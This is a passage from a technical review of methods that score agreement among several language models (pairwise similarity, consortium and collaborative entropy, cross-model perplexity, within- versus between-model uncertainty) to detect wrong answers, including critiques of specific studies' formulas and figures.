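Agreement was also informative for computer code. Two programs can be written differently and still do the same thing, so Liu counted them as agreeing if they produced the same outputs on a shared set of inputs. The panel's programs all agreed on 147 of 164 programming problems, and 95.2% of the agreed solutions passed the tests. On the other 17 problems, 52.9% passed.

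### Different models or better ones

In Liu's main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each question, and several methods each chose one. Self-consistency chose the most common answer among the twelve. The panel method chose the solution whose answer matched the most answers from three other models, which had solved the question separately. On AIME-2024, the panel method raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7% (from 11 to 17 of 30 questions). That was the best possible result, because none of the twelve solutions was right on the remaining 13. The gain was 7.2 points on OlympiadBench, 2.4 on MMLU-Pro and 1.4 on MATH-500. On GPQA, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 35.9%, which was not statistically significant.

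The panel also did better than Qwen's own scores for its candidates, and at least as well as four reward models, which are trained to score solutions. On MATH-500, the panel reached 96.6% and the reward models reached between 92.8% and 95.6%. The panel's lead over the best reward model could be due to chance.

These gains don't show that it helps for models to make different errors. If Claude is better than Qwen at a question, choosing the candidate that Claude agrees with will help even if Claude's errors are a subset of Qwen's. Liu therefore compared panels of two, three or four different models with the same number of samples from one model, averaging over the four models so that both sides had the same mean accuracy. The clearest evidence that different errors help by themselves comes from AIME-2024, where the panels of different models scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher, but that benchmark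 has only 30 questions. On AIME-2025 and GPQA, the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points.

On those questions, the panel reached 70.0% accuracy with one answer from each of four models, while self-consistency reached 43.3% with 32 samples from Qwen. The panel's accuracy also depended on which models were included. Leaving out Claude or Kimi reduced it to 50%, while leaving out Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%.

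Liu also measured error correlations directly on five of the benchmarks. The correlations averaged 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between three Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models in a mixed panel from different companies. Using separate models clearly reduced the overlap in errors. The benefit of using separate companies is much less certain, since the Qwen models' errors were less correlated than the mixed panel's on three of the five benchmarks. The mixed panel's lower average depends heavily on AIME-2024, where its correlation was 0.41 and the Qwen models' was 0.66.

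On AIME-2024, agreement among different models was a worse guide to whether their vote was right than agreement among samples from one model, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower. This goes against the usual case for cross-model agreement. The panel of different models chose the right answer more often, so a more accurate vote doesn't necessarily come with a better signal of when it is wrong. However, the two methods return different answers, so their scores don't describe the same set of errors.

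### When the answer key is wrong

Liu looked at the six GPQA questions on which all four models agreed and were marked wrong. In two cases the models were right, but the grader had failed to recognise an answer such as "1, 2, and 4" because the key had "1, 2, 4". In a third case, the models gave an enthalpy of formation as 1900 kJ/mol, while the key had 11.44 kJ/g, the same quantity per gram. Liu counts this as a shared error because the models followed the same convention about units, but the question could equally be at fault. In a clearer case of shared error, all four models made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and calculated 2,500 revolutions, where the key had 3,536.

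A larger problem with the MMLU-Pro result is that Liu's test seems to have marked many right answers wrong, perhaps because of how it presented the options or read the replies. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered 85% of a sample of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Liu's panel included the same model, yet the panel's vote was right on only 45.8%. If the grading was at fault, the floor of 14.3% may be far too high, because the test would have counted a unanimous error whenever strong models all gave the right answer and the grader rejected it.

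Questions on which strong models are consistently marked wrong are especially likely to be faulty. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked 152 questions from three benchmarks built from public sources, selected because the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. In 148 cases, the fault lay in the question, the reference answer or the grader. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6·P/18, which is equal to it. A shared error can also go unnoticed if whoever wrote the reference answer had the same misconception as the models.

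### What agreement alone cannot identify

Both ρ and s depend on which answers are wrong, so a user can calculate them only for questions covered by an answer key. Agreement scores don't depend on the key. If four models all answer 3,536, changing the key from 3,536 to another number makes all four wrong but leaves every agreement score the same.

Gorbett and colleagues give a precise version of this for two models that judge whether claims are true. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, we can tell that they share an error without knowing arithmetic. If both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they also share an error, but their answers are as consistent as correct ones. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also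 both accept the true claim. We can infer from the contradictions that the shared-error rate is at least 6%, but we can't detect the other 4%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that we can't guarantee a higher minimum from the models' verdicts alone. The only maximum we can guarantee is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which treats all their agreement as possible error.

In their tests on three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. The contradictions were enough to prove a rate of only 2% to 11%. Statisticians also have methods for estimating error rates from agreement alone, but these usually assume that the models err independently given the true answer. Gorbett and colleagues used the best-known method, from 1979, to estimate the maximum possible shared error. On film reviews,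 the estimate was usually lower than the shared error they measured.

Knowing how often each pair of models fails together also doesn't determine how often they all do, as Chen shows with a classical result from probability theory. Suppose three models each fail on half of all queries, and the error correlation is zero for every pair. They might never all fail together, if no model fails on a quarter of the queries and a different pair fails on each of the other three quarters. Or they might all fail on a quarter of the queries, if a different model fails alone on each of the other three quarters. The accuracies and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases. Liu's formula would give 12.5% for both, because it assumes a Beta distribution, which the accuracy and pairwise correlation fully determine.

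Chen tested a different standard assumption against the failures of 67 models on MATH-500. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 questions (5.2%), whereas the prediction from pairwise correlations was 2.1%. The gap was absent for two models and grew with panel size, so it should matter less for a panel of four. It suggests that nearly every model fails on the same few questions, and that there are more of these questions than the pairwise correlations imply.

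### One rate for many queries

Liu measures s as the share of wrong answers that match the most common wrong answer. If only one model errs on a question, its answer is automatically the most common wrong one, so this measure, taken literally, counts an isolated slip as a shared error. Liu attributes 94% of the wrong answers on GSM8K to one dominant misconception per question, but isolated slips could produce much of that figure on a benchmark where the models rarely err.

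Averaging s over queries is a more serious problem. Suppose the average is 0.4. If s is 0.4 on every query, four models that have all erred will all give the common wrong answer with probability 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. But s could also be 1 on 40% of the queries, where a misconception leads every model that errs to the same wrong answer, and 0 on the rest. The probability is then 40%. With the same accuracy and error correlation as before, and with such misconceptions equally common among easy and hard queries, the share of unanimous answers that are wrong rises from 0.4% to about 6%.

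Even 6% is an average over two kinds of query. Unanimous answers would be wrong 14% of the time on queries with a trap and never on queries without one. A user with a single query can't tell from four matching answers which kind it is.

Models' internal activations can help a little in identifying shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of two models to pick out the false claims among those that both accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data used in training, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets it had not seen. A classifier that read only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that read both. One model's activations may therefore partly reveal errors that the panel's agreement hides.

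### How answer options create agreement

A multiple-choice format can make wrong answers coincide. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that when a model's result was far from correct and not among the options, the model often chose the nearest one. For example, two models that wrongly calculate 47 and 52 would give different answers if they had to write down a number, but would both answer 50 if they chose the nearest option from 10, 50, 200 and 900.

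*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, though questions that only one or two models got wrong may inflate that figure. The models systematically missed answers such as "none of the above" and "both", choosing a plausible concrete option instead. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, but the average model scored only about 75%, so voting would still help someone who didn't know which model was best.

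Having only a few answer options to choose from doesn't explain all the matching wrong answers. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and calculated how often their wrong choices would match by chance, given how often each model chose each letter. The expected rates were 27% to 38%, but the actual rates were 50% to 71%. Each comparison involved only 12 to 15 questions that both models got wrong, and the result for one of the three Claude models could be due to chance. Some of the answers marked as correct may also be wrong.

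Options can also make it less likely that every model errs, since a model that doesn't know the answer may still recognise or guess it. Chen tested this by asking the same 79 GPQA questions with and without options. With options, at least one model was right on every question. Without them, mean accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and every model was wrong on ten questions (12.7%). Removing the options therefore makes it more likely that all the models err, which pushes the floor up, but it also allows a wider range of wrong answers, which pushes the floor down. Chen didn't measure how often the models all gave the same wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show which format has the lower floor.

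## Ways to score agreement between models

To measure agreement, a researcher has to turn the models' answers into a number. Liu counts how many models give the most common answer, which works when answers are short and either match or don't. Longer answers need a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing, and two reasonable rules can give the same answers very different scores.

### Average pairwise similarity

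*Epistemic Field Theory* compares every pair of answers to a query and averages the results. For n models,

σ(q) = [2 / n(n − 1)] × Σ sim(answer i, answer j), summed over all pairs.

The function sim runs from 0, for answers with nothing in common, to 1, for answers with the same meaning. Suppose four models answer the acetaminophen query with "N-acetylcysteine", "acetylcysteine", "NAC" and "activated charcoal". The first three are names for the same drug, so three of the six pairs match and σ = 3/6 = 0.5. Comparing the answers letter by letter would give 0 because no two are spelled the same.

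A single model that gives a different answer lowers σ a lot. In this example, the share of models that give the most common answer is 0.75, but σ is 0.5. If the panel splits two against two, σ is 0.33. If two models agree and the other two each give a different answer, σ is 0.17.

The GOLD query from the same study had a σ of 0.167, or 1/6, which is what one matching pair out of six would produce. *Epistemic Field Theory* describes sim as a comparison of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts about the same disease often have similar embeddings, so a more lenient measure might have given every pair of GOLD answers a similarity of 0.8. σ would then also have been 0.8, and a system that accepts answers at that level would have accepted four wrong ones.

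Strict scoring causes the opposite problem by missing real agreement. When the researchers asked what the Ottawa ankle rules are for (deciding whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray), two models were right, two were wrong, and σ was 0. The two right answers almost certainly had something in common, so the measure apparently scored different wordings of the right answer as complete disagreement.

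*Epistemic Field Theory* presents GOLD as a case that σ catches and a majority vote misses. But the vote in that comparison accepts any answer that two of the four models share. A vote that required three matching answers would have rejected the GOLD answers too.

### Error rates at different levels of σ

The study covers 13,728 responses to medical, legal and technical queries from versions of Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek, Gemini Pro and GPT-4o. People checked the responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, a measure of agreement between raters on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 29% of the responses were hallucinations, meaning wrong factual claims. As a predictor of these errors, σ reached an AUROC of 0.787. The error rate was 50.1% where σ was below 0.2 and 5.8% where it was 1. (Another version of the preprint gives 51.9% and 5.9% for the same number of responses.)

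A system can withhold its answer unless σ reaches some threshold. The first three columns below come from the study, and the last is calculated from them by subtraction.

| Threshold for σ | Responses that pass | Errors among all that pass | Errors between this threshold and the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72.8% | 21.7% | 39% |
| 0.4 | 57.0% | 16.9% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 38.2% | 11.9% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 29.5% | 8.2% | 20% |
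| 1 | 24.5% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Answers that pass a threshold of 0.8 have an error rate of 8.2%. But a user whose query scored 0.85 should expect an error rate of about 20%, because the low average comes almost entirely from queries with a σ of exactly 1. At the same threshold, the gate withholds about 3,700 wrong responses, but also 6,000 others, most of them correct.

The responses came from four-turn conversations whose turns differed greatly in difficulty. In the third turn, 44.7% of responses were wrong and the average σ was 0.37. In the fourth, 2.9% were wrong and the average σ was 0.76. Based on the four turns' error rates, a score that used only the turn number would have an AUROC of about 0.70. Much of σ's AUROC of 0.787 may therefore come from separating easy types of query from hard ones. Difficulty is a real property of the queries, but someone who knew the turn number could get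 much of this information without a panel.

The figures for full agreement are inconsistent. In 813 of the 840 groups of four responses with a σ of 1, all four responses were correct. The other 27 groups contain 108 responses, so at most 3.2% of the responses at σ = 1 can be wrong, but the reported error rate is 5.8%. Either one of the figures is wrong or the two counts use different definitions of an error.

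*Epistemic Field Theory* reports AUROCs of 0.358 to 0.377 for SelfCheck methods, which compare repeated samples from one model. These are worse than guessing. One possible cause is a coding mistake that treated consistency as a sign of risk. Another is that the models really were more consistent when they were wrong, much as Mason and Anand's models were more confident when they were wrong. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROCs to between 0.62 and 0.64, which is still lower than σ's, but by about 0.15 instead of 0.41.

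Majority voting scored 0.518, close to guessing, but it has only two possible outputs and accepts any answer that at least two of the four models share. Counting the models that share the answer would have been a fairer baseline.

### The formula behind the score

*Epistemic Field Theory* turns σ into a probability of error with the formula

P(H) = (1 − σ) × η,

where H is a hallucination and η, the "noise coefficient", is the model's error rate on queries with a σ below 0.5. It ranges from 0.342 for Claude Sonnet to 0.565 for GPT-4o. For a query with a σ of 0.6, the formula gives Claude an error probability of 0.4 × 0.342, or about 14%. Calculating η requires checked answers, so the formula needs an answer key even though σ doesn't.

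When σ is 1, the formula gives an error rate of zero for every model, but the study found errors there. The formula is given in the supplement as an upper limit on the error rate. For σ between 0.8 and 1, that limit is at most 0.2 × 0.565, or about 11%, but the actual rate was about 20%.

The formula also conflicts with the definition of η, which is a model's average error rate on queries with a σ below 0.5. The formula multiplies η by 1 − σ, which is less than 1 unless σ is 0, so it must predict too few errors on the queries used to calculate η.

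A second result gives a lower limit on the probability that every model is right, σ^(1/η̄), where η̄ is the largest noise coefficient in the panel. When σ is 1, the limit guarantees that every model is right, but the APA query is a counterexample. The limit is also lower for better models. When σ is 0.8, it is 67% for this panel, but it would be only 11% if the largest coefficient were 0.1. *Epistemic Field Theory* describes the limit as an intuition rather than a strict inequality.

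The argument for this limit assumes that the models err independently. In the data, errors by pairs of models had correlations of 0.49 to 0.55, and a majority of the panel was wrong 2.96 times as often as it would be if errors were independent. The supplement defines independence for a fixed query, so these correlations could come from differences in difficulty between queries, which the definition allows. But the proof also assumes that no model has a probability above η̄ of failing on any query. That can't hold for hard queries, because η̄ is an average over queries of varying difficulty.

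None of these faults affects the AUROC. σ works reasonably well as a ranking in this study, but the probabilities calculated from it are unreliable.

### Choosing a threshold

The error rate of 8.2% at a threshold of 0.8 was measured for these four models on these queries. Kostka and Chudziak (2026) point out in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* that measures of this kind are useful heuristics but provide no statistical limit on errors once a system is in use.

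As with Liu's formula, anyone using the threshold in a new field has to check some answers there. A strict threshold's error rate is hard to estimate because few responses pass. For example, if someone labels 300 responses, about 90 pass, and 8% of those are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%.

### Entropy across a panel

Another approach is to group answers by meaning and measure how spread out the groups are. When all the answers come from one model, researchers call this semantic entropy. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, extended it to several models. Their version, consortium entropy, takes four steps:

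1. Draw N answers in total, the same number from each model.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one cluster.
3. Let P(C) be the share of all N answers that fall in cluster C.
4. Calculate −Σ P(C) log P(C) over all the clusters.

If four models each give ten answers and all 40 match, the entropy is 0. If 30 answers fall in one cluster and 10 in another, it is 0.56. Two clusters of 20 give 0.69. The panel's answer is the one in the largest cluster.

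Till and colleagues tested many panels drawn from 15 open models on eleven sets of questions. The questions were all multiple-choice or mathematical, so a program could decide which answers matched, avoiding the problems with sim. They compared each panel, which gave about 40 answers in total, with each of its members giving that many answers alone. Among 586 panels of strong, evenly matched models, the panel's AUROC was on average 5.6% higher than the median member's, but only 1.8% higher than the best member's. The panel beat its best member in 92% of cases. All these panels draw on the same 15 models, so they amount to far fewer than 586 independent tests.

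The main benefit is therefore protection against choosing the wrong model, so someone who already knows which model is best for a task gains little. Evenly matched panels that included weaker models beat their best member's AUROC only 68% of the time, partly because weak models often disagreed with correct answers. Till and colleagues also mention that an expert model can be outvoted by others that share a mistake.

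Consortium entropy can't distinguish a panel whose members contradict each other from one whose members are each undecided. If two models always answer A and the other two always answer B, the entropy is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if every model answers A half the time and B half the time. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, propose a score, Collaborative Entropy, that separates the two cases:

CoE = average of H(pᵢ) + average of KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄).

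Here pᵢ is model i's distribution over the clusters, p̄ is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ(C) log[pᵢ(C)/p̄(C)], which measures how far a model's distribution is from the panel's average. The first term is within-model uncertainty and the second is between-model uncertainty. The terms are 0 and 0.69 for the panel of contradicting models, and 0.69 and 0 for the panel of undecided models.

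If the models have equal weights, the total is H(p̄), the entropy of the pooled answers, which is the same quantity used in consortium entropy. This is because the average of KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) equals H(p̄) minus the average of H(pᵢ), and the total adds the average of H(pᵢ) back. Sun and colleagues contribute the split into two parts. Hamidieh and colleagues separate the parts differently, by subtracting each model's similarity to itself. Neither part has a single cause, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model that doesn't know the answer may spread its samples over several invented answers, which raises within-model uncertainty.

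CoE was tested on 200 trivia questions with small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. With two models, it had an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.670 for the models' average semantic entropy. With three, it had 0.772, compared with 0.687. Each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the two-model difference means little and the three-model difference is only suggestive.

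The same table contains at least one impossible figure. The three-model panel was right on 37.5% of questions. Discarding the most uncertain 5% could raise that to 39.5% at most, even if every discarded answer were wrong, but the table gives 43.7%.

### A second model reads the answer

The scores so far require every model to write its own answer. Gorbett and Jana instead give the first model's answer to a second model and measure how improbable the second model finds it. If the answer has T tokens, its *cross-model perplexity* is

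exp[−(1/T) Σ log p(token t)],

where p(token t) is the probability the second model assigns to that token, given the query and the earlier part of the answer. If the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would give 1.18.

A related score, *cross-model entropy*, is the entropy of the second model's probabilities, averaged over the positions in the answer. It measures how unsure the second model is about what comes next. If the first model wrote "1942" but the second is almost certain the answer should be "1941", perplexity is high but entropy can be low.

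The table below shows mean AUROCs for pairs in which the second model was over five percentage points more accurate than the first. The methods in the two right-hand columns require the models to write further answers.

| Benchmark | First model's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy | Whether the two models' answers match | Semantic entropy of the first model, ten samples |
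|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.586 | 0.749 | 0.628 | 0.756 | 0.611 |
| TriviaQA with source text | 0.719 | 0.679 | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.747 |
| TriviaQA without source text | 0.774 | 0.761 | 0.737 | 0.789 | 0.804 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.898 | 0.728 |

Cross-model perplexity clearly beat the first model's own entropy on MMLU but was slightly worse on both versions of TriviaQA. Checking whether the two models gave the same answer did better than either cross-model score on every benchmark. The difference was largest on GSM8K, where having the second model solve the problem seems to reveal far more than having it read the first model's solution. The cross-model scores take less compute, because the second model processes the text once and generates none, but they require access to its token probabilities.

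Qwen-7B solved 90% of the GSM8K problems and a small Llama model solved 37%. Checking Llama's answers against Qwen's gave an AUROC of 0.985. Qwen's greater accuracy may explain much of this result, because an answer that matched Qwen's was usually correct.

Gorbett and Jana argue that on MMLU a different training background matters more than greater accuracy, because perplexity worked no better when the gap in accuracy was larger. Five of the pairs they left out of these averages, across MMLU and TriviaQA, had accuracies within five points of each other, and in all five the answering model's own entropy beat cross-model perplexity. The difference was largest on TriviaQA, where Qwen-7B's perplexity on Mistral-7B's answers scored 0.421 and Mistral-7B's own entropy scored 0.847. These results suggest that a different background may not be enough on its own, though five pairs are too few to settle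 the matter.

Perplexity is also sensitive to wording. A second model that assigns a high probability to "acetylcysteine" may assign a low one to "NAC", even though both names refer to the same drug.

### Scores for a query and scores for an answer

Average pairwise similarity and consortium entropy each give one score for the whole query. On the Ottawa query, two answers are right and two are wrong, but all four get the same σ, so no threshold can separate them. Cross-model perplexity scores each answer separately and could, in principle, distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

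But cross-model perplexity is a poor measure of a question's difficulty. If the first model makes a mistake on an easy question, a second model that can answer it correctly will assign that mistake a very low probability, so the perplexity will be high. On a hard question, both models may assign a high probability to the same wrong answer, so the perplexity will be low.

Cross-model entropy falls between the two. On MMLU, where an answer is a single token, the second model's probabilities depend only on the question, so the score is the same whatever the first model answers. It measures how unsure the second model is about the question.

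We can also use a panel's answers to score both the individual answers and the query. An answer's score is the share of the other models that gave the same answer. If three of four models agree, each of their answers scores 2/3 and the fourth scores 0. The average of these scores, 0.5, is σ, which measures agreement on the query but doesn't show which answer the panel supports. The individual scores do show this, but they give 0 to a correct answer that only one model gave.

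### When a model declines to answer

All these scores need a rule for replies such as "I don't know". Suppose we ask four models who wrote a novel, and two name the same author while two say they don't know. If refusals count as ordinary answers, two of the six pairs match and σ is 0.33. If refusals never count as matches, only one pair matches and σ is 0.17. If we leave refusals out, the only remaining pair matches and σ is 1.

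If refusals are treated as an ordinary answer, four models that all decline form a single cluster, so σ is 1 and the entropy is 0, the same scores as for four correct answers. Leaving refusals out loses useful evidence, because a model that refuses would often have answered wrongly.

Leading models differ widely in how often they refuse to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions that measures both what models know and whether they recognise gaps in their knowledge. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, calculates what share of the responses that aren't fully correct are wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers. The firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late October 2026, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

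How often models guess instead of refusing to answer can change a panel's agreement even when its members know equally little. Suppose four models don't know the answer to a query, and each independently guesses with a probability of 50% and otherwise refuses. At least two will guess 69% of the time, and a score can detect disagreement if their guesses differ. If each guesses with a probability of 4%, at least two will guess less than 1% of the time. Almost all the evidence that the query is hard is then in the refusals, so a score that leaves them out will miss it.

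Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the score is for. A model that refuses hasn't answered the question, so someone estimating difficulty would normally count that as a failure. *Epistemic Field Theory* aims to predict false claims, so it doesn't count refusals as errors. In the fourth turn of its conversations, 7.4% of responses were refusals and 2.9% were false claims, so counting refusals as failures would more than triple the failure rate.

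Changing one model's effort setting could change a panel's agreement on hard queries, even if the queries and models stay the same. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort in late October, while the current results show 4% at medium effort.

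## Telling ambiguity from missing knowledge

When models give different answers, the right response depends on why. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, match three causes to remedies. If a model lacks the fact, the system should look it up or decline to answer. If the query has many good answers, such as a request to name an animal that lives in the desert, the system can give any of them. If the wording is ambiguous, the system should ask what the user means. A low agreement score doesn't show which cause applies. The query could also be hard to work out, have no answer, or concern a fact that only a few models learned in training.

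We can separate some of these causes by asking every model the same question several times, then comparing the variation within each model's answers to the variation between models.

### Splitting the entropy

"What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country, whose capital is Tbilisi, or the US state, whose capital is Atlanta. Suppose each of four models names each city half the time. We then ask the same models when a certain village school opened, and two of them always answer 1874 while the other two always answer 1881. As with the undecided and contradicting panels in the previous section, the pooled entropy is 0.69 in both cases. The between-model term in the score that Sun and colleagues use tells them apart:

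between-model uncertainty = H(pooled answers) − average of H(each model's answers).

| Panel of four | Pooled entropy | Average entropy of each model | Between-model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model splits 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two models always give one answer, two always give the other | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Two models give one answer 80% of the time, two give it 20% of the time | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

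The difference measures how much easier it is to predict an answer once we know which model wrote it. Knowing the model doesn't help for Georgia, but for the school it tells us the exact answer. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits the formal version of this split to Depeweg and colleagues (2018). Researchers usually call the within-model part *aleatoric* uncertainty, which belongs to the question, and the between-model part *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. The idea is that well-trained models should all learn that a query has two readings, whereas gaps in knowledge vary from model to model.

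With only one model, the pooled answers are that model's answers, so between-model uncertainty is always zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the formula then attributes all of the model's uncertainty to the question, even when the model lacks the fact. It adds that how the formula divides uncertainty depends on which models we compare.

Separating disagreement within models from disagreement between them takes more samples than a simple agreement score. With one answer from each model, we can't observe variation within models, so all the disagreement seems to lie between them. Two answers each are better but still misleading. A model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will repeat its first answer half the time and look certain. For four such models, on average, the formula gives a between-model uncertainty of about 0.28, although the true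 value is zero.

### Why the two parts don't match the two causes

Goloburda and colleagues built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one has several good answers, and one is ambiguous because it leaves out a necessary detail. One ambiguous question asks which club first won "all three of those tournaments" without naming the tournaments. They tested three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. On the ambiguous questions, the models nearly always answered one reading instead of asking for clarification.

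An ambiguous query therefore doesn't necessarily make any one model's answers vary. If two models always answer Tbilisi and two always answer Atlanta, the numbers are the same as for the village school, and the formula counts the ambiguity as missing knowledge. If all four always answer Tbilisi, their answers show no sign of ambiguity.

Missing knowledge can also look like ambiguity. Suppose none of the four models has learned when the school opened, and each assigns equal probability to the same ten years. The pooled entropy and the average entropy are both 2.30, so between-model uncertainty is zero. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives a more extreme example, a model that doesn't use the preceding text and always gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. Such a model is perfectly calibrated, and four of them would give identical probabilities,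 despite missing everything they could have learned from the text. The paper therefore divides missing knowledge into a part that disagreement among models can reveal and a part that it can't.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested the entropy formula on a panel of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They measured missing knowledge as the distance between the panel's pooled answers and a reference distribution, which they estimated from Wikipedia. For a request to name one princess in the film *Frozen*, they found 188 passages supporting Elsa and 91 supporting Anna, so the reference gives Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. They then calculated how often, of two questions, the one with more between-model uncertainty also had the larger distance. Guessing would give 0.5. On trivia questions with one answer, the result was 0.85 to 0.87. On two sets of questions with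 several possible answers, it was 0.50 to 0.51 for one set and 0.58 to 0.60 for the other.

This is partly because models can differ without lacking any knowledge. If one model always names Elsa and another always names Anna, between-model uncertainty is at its maximum for two models, yet both answers are right. But the reference distribution is a strange standard for such questions. A panel that always named Elsa would count as badly uninformed for never naming Anna, even though all its answers would be correct. The near-chance results therefore show that between-model uncertainty is a poor predictor of distance from Wikipedia's proportions, which is not quite the same as error.

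Reading the answers often helps more than calculating their entropy. If some models answer Tbilisi and others Atlanta, the disagreement probably comes from the question's wording, since both cities are capitals of a Georgia. But one school is unlikely to have opened in both 1874 and 1881, so if models give both dates, some of them are probably wrong.

### Comparing a model with itself and with others

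Hamidieh and colleagues measure the same two kinds of variation using the similarity of answers, without needing to group them or know their probabilities. Self-similarity is the average similarity between two answers from the model we want to check. Cross-model similarity is the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. Then

- within-model uncertainty = 1 − self-similarity
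- between-model uncertainty = self-similarity − cross-model similarity

Suppose a model always answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Of four other models, three always answer 1941 and one always answers 1942. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers have a similarity of 0, the first model's self-similarity is 1 and its cross-model similarity is 0.25. Its within-model uncertainty is therefore 0, and the between-model uncertainty is 0.75.

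Ideally, we would compare the model with one whose answers followed the true distribution. No such model is available, so Hamidieh and colleagues substitute a panel of models and set three conditions for it. The panel should cover a wide range of plausible answers, its members shouldn't be near-copies of one another, and each should count in proportion to its credibility. Hamidieh told MIT News that taking models from different companies was the easiest way to meet all three and worked better than more complicated methods. Adding noise to copies of a single model gave smaller gains.

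The panel consisted of Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hamidieh and colleagues weighted them equally on the grounds that they performed similarly, but their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 35% to 69%.

They tested each model on 100 prompts from each of ten tasks, and a larger Llama model graded the answers. For a fair comparison, they always used ten answers per prompt, either all from the model under test or two from each of the five models. In the table, AUROCs are averages over the five models, and "total" is the sum of within-model and between-model uncertainty. The last two columns show accuracy after discarding the most uncertain 20% of answers.

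| Task | AUROC, within-model | AUROC, between-model | AUROC, total | Accuracy using within-model | Accuracy using total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| WMT16 (German to English translation) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 26.5% | 27.3% |
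| NQ-open (questions from web searches) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 57.2% | 57.5% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| QASPER (questions on scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 39.5% | 40.8% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 75.0% | 73.0% |

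Total uncertainty had the highest average AUROC on every task. Pooled over all tasks and models, it reached 0.746, compared with 0.707 for within-model uncertainty. Discarding a fifth of the answers raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average, and accuracy fell slightly on two tasks. The large AUROC gains on CoQA and WMT16 are based on only three to nine errors per model on each task, because the models were right at least 91% of the time on both.

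These results support comparing models, but they say little about whether the split works. When we add the two parts, self-similarity cancels out:

(1 − self-similarity) + (self-similarity − cross-model similarity) = 1 − cross-model similarity.

The best score is therefore plain disagreement with the panel. In a further test on TriviaQA, total uncertainty computed from one answer from each of the five models had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the model under test. One answer per model leaves no variation within models to measure. Twenty answers from the model under test alone gave only 0.71 to 0.84.

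Between-model uncertainty was most useful when a model's own answers were most consistent. Hamidieh and colleagues sorted the answers into three groups by within-model uncertainty. In the most consistent group, between-model uncertainty was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and the gap was smaller in the other two groups. The gap was also clear among the most consistent 5% of answers. This follows from the formula. If a model always gives the same answer, its self-similarity is 1, and between-model uncertainty is its disagreement with the panel. If all the models guess among the same ten invented names, self-similarity and cross-model similarity are both about 0.1, so between-model uncertainty is near zero even though every guess is wrong.

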